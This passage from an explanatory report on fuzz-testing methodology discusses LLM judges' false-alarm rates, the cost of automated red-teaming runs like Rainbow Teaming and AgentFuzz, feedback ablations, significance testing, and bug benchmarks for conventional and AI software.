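| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

If a prompt triggers a failure in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. When searching for such prompts, it is better to try many prompts once and repeat only those that fail. Suppose one prompt in 100 has this kind of fault and the budget is 5,900 runs. Running 100 prompts 59 times each catches about one faulty prompt on average, while running 5,900 prompts once each covers 59 faulty ones and catches about three.

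Randomness can make a metamorphic relation look broken, as it can with robot policies that follow instructions. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time with either of two wordings, a single comparison will give one right answer and one wrong answer 9.5% of the time, even though the wording makes no difference. Testers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, which Liu and colleagues set to 0 for both AgentFuzz and the agents. The results then apply less directly to users who run the agent at a higher temperature.

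### Rare failures and false alarms

A judge's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are real failures, and a judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 2% of acceptable responses. It catches 9 failures and raises about 200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. If a second judge with the same error rates checked those alarms, it would confirm about 8 of the real ones and 4 of the false ones, so about two thirds of the confirmed alarms would be real. This assumes the two judges make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they are similar models.

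Three recent papers compare a judge with people in enough detail to calculate these rates. *SARSteer* (2025) checked 500 safety verdicts on models that process audio. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked verdicts on 855 pairs of responses, one written with access to stored memories and one without. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked a judge that graded answers to legal questions. The last column estimates how many alarms would be real if the error rates stayed the same but only one response in 1,000 were a failure.

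| Judge | Acceptable responses flagged | Failures missed | Alarms that were real | Alarms real at 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 14% | 2% | 81% | 0.7% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 5% | 5% | 69% | 2.1% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 17% | 1% | 61% | 0.6% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 15% | 3% | 72% | 0.6% |

Overall agreement with people can hide this problem. The two sets of verdicts in *Remembering More, Risking More* matched human labels 95% and 87% of the time.

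Other judges tend to miss real failures instead. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. One missed about twenty violations for every acceptable response it flagged. A fuzzer with such a judge would discard many of the failures it had found.

Some results are more encouraging. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five judges matched the human majority on 92.2% of 500 responses. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though on only 80 examples. But a fuzzer produces unusual inputs, and judges that are accurate on ordinary responses may be less accurate on the responses to those inputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses from unfamiliar models and attacks, and many did little better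 than chance.

A search that follows a judge's score also tends to find the judge's mistakes. In *SARSteer*, all 43 false alarms were responses that refused a request and then discussed the subject harmlessly. A fuzzer that rewarded these alarms would collect more prompts that lead to such refusals. Samvelyan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared a search that maximised one safety classifier's score with a search that used a judge to compare pairs of responses. The first search did better according to the classifier but worse according to GPT-4, which had guided neither search. The classifier's score also soon reached its maximum of 1, which left the search little to improve, whereas a pairwise judge can still identify the worse of two failures.

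Testers should count failures with a different judge from the one that guided the search, and have people check a sample. In a cybersecurity application of Rainbow Teaming, the automated judge counted every final prompt as a successful attack, while human experts confirmed 80% to 94% of them.

### The cost of a test

Most of a fuzzer's computation can go to the models that rewrite prompts and judge responses, rather than to the target. In most of the Rainbow Teaming experiments, each round took two calls to rewrite the prompt, one to get the target's response and four to judge it. A run of 2,000 rounds therefore needed 14,000 calls, each for a batch of prompts, and typically took about two days on a large GPU cluster.

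AgentFuzz was much cheaper because it targeted specific operations and spent at most five minutes on each. It used an average of 690,000 tokens per agent, which cost at most $6.90 at January 2025 prices, or about $4 per vulnerability. These figures exclude processor time and the work of setting up each agent by hand.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time, which token counts don't measure. If a person needs five minutes to check each report, checking ToolFuzz's 1,156 reports of wrong answers would take about 96 hours, including about 44 hours spent on false alarms.

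## How can one show that a feedback signal helps?

To show that a feedback signal helps, a tester has to run the same fuzzer with and without it and compare the results. A high bug count alone is not enough, because it may be due to good seeds, a well-made harness, a sensitive oracle or a fast fuzzer.

In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) ran such a check on DARWIN, an award-winning fuzzer for ordinary programs that learns which mutations work best on its current target. They replaced the learned choice with a random one that changed at regular intervals, and found no significant difference in coverage. DARWIN ranked above AFL in the same experiments, but varying the mutations at random may be enough to explain its higher ranking.

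### Removing only the feedback

The fuzzer with feedback and the version without it need the same seeds, mutations, oracle and machine time. The version without feedback must also be able to apply one mutation on top of another, which the baselines for TensorFuzz and the 2026 study of transformers may not have done. If the version with feedback adds one variant in 500 to its corpus, the version without it can add each variant with a probability of 1 in 500.

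The control should not calculate the signal, or it spends time computing feedback it doesn't use, as may have happened in the original MDPFuzz comparison. It is useful to compare the fuzzer with and without the signal twice, once for the same number of tests to see whether the signal leads to better inputs, and once for the same time to see whether those inputs justify the extra computation. Many published ablations, including FlashFuzz's, leave this experiment out.

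Testing with one set of seeds is not enough either. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) ran AFL on the video converter FFmpeg with and without coverage feedback. The table shows the median number of crashing inputs after 24 hours.

| Version | Starting from an empty file | Starting from one generated video |
|---|---|---|
| AFL with coverage | 382.5 | 102 |
| AFL without coverage | 0 | 5,000 |

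AFL needed feedback to find anything when it started from an empty file, but it seemed to do far better without feedback when it started from a valid video. However, AFL stops saving crashes at 5,000 and can't filter out duplicates with coverage turned off, so the 5,000 crashing inputs it saved without feedback may come from very few bugs.

Small differences in the set-up can also favour one fuzzer. Schloegel and colleagues examined the published files of PolyFuzz and found that its seeds for one target covered 814 transitions, while the seeds published for a competing fuzzer covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers replied that they had used the same seeds for all fuzzers in their experiments but had not kept them. FishFuzz covered 8.44% more transitions than AFL++ on one program when both were measured on a copy containing FishFuzz's own instrumentation, but 1.69% more on a copy with standard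 instrumentation.

### What guidance costs

Suppose an unguided fuzzer runs 1,000 tests per second and one test in a million fails. Calculating a feedback signal cuts the speed to 200 tests per second. If the signal does not improve the tests, the results are:

```
Failures per hour = tests per second × 3,600 × failures per test

Unguided:  1,000 × 3,600 × 1/1,000,000 = 3.6
Guided:      200 × 3,600 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.72
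```

To get back to 3.6 failures per hour, the signal has to raise the failure rate to five per million tests. In general, the failure rate per test must rise by the same factor by which the speed falls. The GPU coverage in cuFuzz cuts the number of tests per second by 67%, so the factor is about three. For MDPFuzz in the CARLA simulator, it is only about 1.08, because the density calculation takes less than a second of a test that lasts about twelve seconds. A tester with a slow target can therefore use an elaborate signal without needing a large rise in the failure rate.

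This calculation treats all failures as equally valuable, which can be misleading. Suppose the program has a second fault, triggered by one random test in ten billion. The unguided fuzzer needs about 2,800 hours to find it. If feedback raises that rate to one in ten million but doesn't help with the first fault, the guided fuzzer finds the second fault in about 14 hours. The guided fuzzer is then the better tool for anyone who wants both faults, even though it reports 0.8 failures per hour in total, less than a quarter of the unguided figure.

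### When random testing is more efficient

In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) work out how much extra time a tester can spend on guidance before random testing becomes more efficient. They divide all possible inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none does. A random tester picks inputs blindly and often returns to groups it has already tried. An ideal systematic tester picks exactly one input from each group, but each of its tests takes longer.

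The first goal they consider is to try enough groups to account for a share *x* of all inputs. The systematic tester loses its advantage if its time per test exceeds this limit:

```
time per random test / (e × x × (1 − x))        where e ≈ 2.718
```

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is 90% of inputs, the limit is 10 / (2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 41 milliseconds. For 99%, the limit rises to about 370 milliseconds, because most of a random tester's late tests fall in groups it has already tried.

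The second goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. If that time is enough for *n* random tests, there are *k* groups, and the smallest group that reveals an error contains a share *q* of all inputs, then a systematic test may take at most this many times as long as a random one:

```
(n / k) / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)
```

The limit is about 13 for 5,000 random tests and 1,000 groups when the smallest failing group contains one input in 10,000. It rises to about 1,000 if that group contains one input in a million. Resource-intensive guidance is therefore easiest to justify when the remaining faults are rare.

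No real feedback signal makes a fuzzer as good as this ideal tester. Coverage leads a fuzzer to new code, but many of the inputs it keeps reveal the same error or none. In practice, a signal must therefore add less overhead than these limits allow, and even in Böhme and Paul's simulations the ideal tester had to be significantly faster than the first tester to stay ahead. Böhme and Paul also assume that an input always gives the same result, which is often untrue of driving simulators and language models.

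Under this model, random testing finds many errors at first, but its rate of discovery decays exponentially. As a practical compromise, a tester could start without guidance and switch it on when new errors become scarce.

### Telling a real difference from luck

Fuzzers make random choices, so two runs of the same fuzzer can give very different results. Klees and colleagues compared AFL with a modified version, AFLFast, on a program called nm. In one pair of runs, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast.

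A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In a hypothetical experiment, four guided runs find 5, 6, 6 and 8 distinct faults, and four unguided runs find 4, 5, 6 and 7. The Mann–Whitney U test, the usual choice in fuzzing research, ranks the eight results from lowest to highest. There are 70 ways to divide eight results into two groups of four, and in 40 of them the groups' ranks differ at least as much as they do here, which gives a p-value of 40/70, or 0.57. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05, so this experiment is no evidence that the guidance helps.

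With three runs per version, the test cannot reach that threshold. There are 20 ways to divide six results into three guided and three unguided runs. Even if every guided run beats every unguided one, two of the 20 divisions are that extreme (one in each direction), so the p-value is 0.10. With four runs per version, it can be as low as 0.03. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten, and more if the difference is small.

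A significant difference can still be too small to matter, so testers should also report an effect size. The Vargha–Delaney measure is the probability that a randomly chosen guided run beats a randomly chosen unguided one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither version is better, and 1 means the guided version always wins. In the example, the guided runs score 10.5 across 16 pairings, which gives a value of 0.66.

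Testing many signals also makes false positives more likely. A researcher who compares six useless signals with a control on ten targets makes 60 comparisons, and about three of them will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Such a study needs a stricter significance threshold.

Run length can also change which fuzzer wins. With a different set of seeds for nm, AFLFast was significantly ahead after six hours, but AFL was significantly ahead after 24. Long, repeated runs take a lot of computing time for AI systems. A typical Rainbow Teaming run took about two days on a large GPU cluster, so ten runs with a feature and ten without would take about 40 days.

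### Counting faults instead of crashes

Klees and colleagues also showed that counting failing inputs can greatly overstate the number of bugs. They collected 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small tool for reading C++ names, and that AFL had classed as unique because of their coverage. Developers had since fixed many bugs in cxxfilt, so the researchers ran every input on 812 later versions. If the same fix stopped two inputs from crashing the program, they counted both as one bug. Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs.

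AFLFast found far more crashing inputs than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but when Klees and colleagues counted bugs instead, its advantage was small (p = 0.066). Another common shortcut is to group crashes by the last few function calls before the crash, which gave 595 groups for the nine bugs. About 16% of those groups mixed inputs from different bugs, so a tester who kept one input per group could have thrown away the only evidence of a bug.

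This method doesn't work for a trained model, because retraining doesn't fix one fault at a time. Testers have to rely on estimates, such as the number of groups of similar errors.

### How published evaluations hold up

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. More than half did not report the number of runs, which probably means there was only one. Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 papers from leading conferences and found that 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, such as a range of results.

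Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight of the papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. FuzzJIT's developers had reported that it achieved 16% to 33% more coverage than a rival fuzzer on three JavaScript engines. In the reproduction, it achieved 2% to 12% less, possibly because the original comparison used an outdated version of the rival. MemLock found many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but MemLock's crashes came from only three bugs, while AFL found four bugs. Schloegel and colleagues chose papers whose evaluations had caught their attention, so the failure rate across the field is probably lower.

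New bugs in real software are more convincing than crash counts, but they also need checking. Thirty-five of the papers together claimed 339 official vulnerability numbers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged the bugs behind 43% of these, another 26% were not yet public, and the rest were invalid or ignored.

### Does more code coverage mean more bugs?

Many researchers measure coverage instead of counting bugs, because bugs are rare and hard to count. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested this substitute by running each of ten fuzzers on 24 ordinary programs, 20 times per program and 23 hours per run. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which were caused by 235 distinct bugs.

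On average, coverage and the number of bugs found had a correlation of 0.91 over the course of a run. Both totals can only rise as a fuzzer keeps running, which makes the high correlation less impressive. Comparing fuzzers with each other is more useful, and their rankings by coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 means identical order. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with more coverage found fewer bugs on some programs, usually 10% to 20% of them.

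In July 2026, Madadi, Lee and colleagues suggested in *In Bugs We Trust* that noise in the bug counts themselves is part of the explanation. They repeatedly split a set of test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. FuzzBench is the platform Böhme and colleagues used, and Magma is a collection of programs with known bugs.

| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement, FuzzBench | Agreement, Magma |
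|---|---|---|---|
| By coverage | By coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs | By bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage | By bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage was better than bug counts at predicting which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs. This is a good reason to report both. The result applies to code coverage in ordinary programs, and so probably to libraries and compilers, but it doesn't support using neuron coverage, whose link to faults is much weaker. Experiments still need a control, because a fuzzer that uses coverage as feedback has an advantage when coverage is also the score.

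When each ranking used just one program, agreement between bug-based rankings was only 0.07 on FuzzBench and 0.18 on Magma. Many AI fuzzers have been compared on only one or two libraries, so their order might well change on a third. The choice of programs also matters, since *Fuzzing* (2022), a study of benchmark properties, found that program size significantly affects how fuzzers rank by coverage.

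### Known bugs in AI software

A benchmark of known bugs makes it easier to count the bugs a fuzzer finds. Magma puts 138 bugs that developers had already fixed back into recent versions of nine programs. A small check for each bug records whether an input reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the bug. This shows testers when a fuzzer reaches faulty code without triggering the bug, which was a recurring problem with compilers.

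*Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* collected 627 real bugs that users had reported in PyTorch and TensorFlow and tried FreeFuzz, DeepREL and DocTer on them. Of the 257 bugs that the tools could in principle detect, they found 22 between them, or about 9%. Adding a simple generator of boundary values and unusual data types helped each tool find another 12 to 14. None of the three tools uses coverage feedback, so the low share is not evidence against coverage feedback. But the gain from the generator suggests that testers should try simple improvements to the inputs before they build an elaborate feedback signal.

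Böhme and colleagues point out that benchmarks of known bugs are also biased. They make a fuzzer look better than it is if it helped discover some of the bugs, and worse if it is good at finding undiscovered ones. The bugs in the deep learning benchmark came from users' reports, which favour faults that people run into during normal work.

For other AI systems, the material for a benchmark exists only in pieces:

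- **Compilers:** The 123 TorchDynamo bugs that Yuan and colleagues studied could form the core of one. Someone would have to rebuild the old PyTorch version for each bug and write a check that recognises it.
- **Simulators:** Mazouni and Gotlieb's map of failing starting states in Lunar Lander could serve as a benchmark for one small task. Full driving simulators are too slow and too variable for such a map.
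- **Agents:** The 34 vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz found are in specific versions of open-source programs, so other fuzzers could look for them. But these agents also depend on language models, and an update to the model can change which prompts reach the faulty code.
- **Trained models:** These are the hardest case, because a model has no list of fixes that would define its separate faults. Guo and colleagues call more standardised benchmarks for coverage-guided testing of models a pressing need.

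### Planted faults

Testers can also plant faults themselves, so that they know how many there are, where they are and which input triggers each one. They can plant as many as they need, but it is hard to make them resemble real faults. LAVA-M, a popular set of four small programs with planted bugs, has more than 2,000 in one program. The bugs follow a simple pattern, and fairly simple techniques can find them all. A fuzzer tuned to that pattern can score very well on LAVA-M and do no better on real software.

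Real bugs have also survived the developers' own tests and often years of fuzzing, so they tend to need unusual conditions to trigger them. *FIXREVERTER* (2022) tries to make planted bugs more realistic by finding and undoing code that resembles a typical bug fix, such as a check on a value before the program uses it. Görz (2022), in *How to Compare Fuzzers*, argues for planting a large and diverse set of small faults, so that no fuzzer can find them all or adapt to a few. Running a fuzzer against so many faulty versions takes a very large amount of computation with traditional methods.

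Researchers have planted faults in GPU kernels, trained models and, in TensorFuzz's case, a loss function. Tests with planted faults are useful for checking that a signal works at all, but they are weaker evidence that it finds natural errors, especially if the person who designed the signal also chose the fault. A network with randomly altered weights may fail on a wide range of inputs, while a well-trained one may fail only on unusual road scenes or rare phrasings. If a signal beats its control on the altered network, the tester still needs to repeat the comparison on the intact one.
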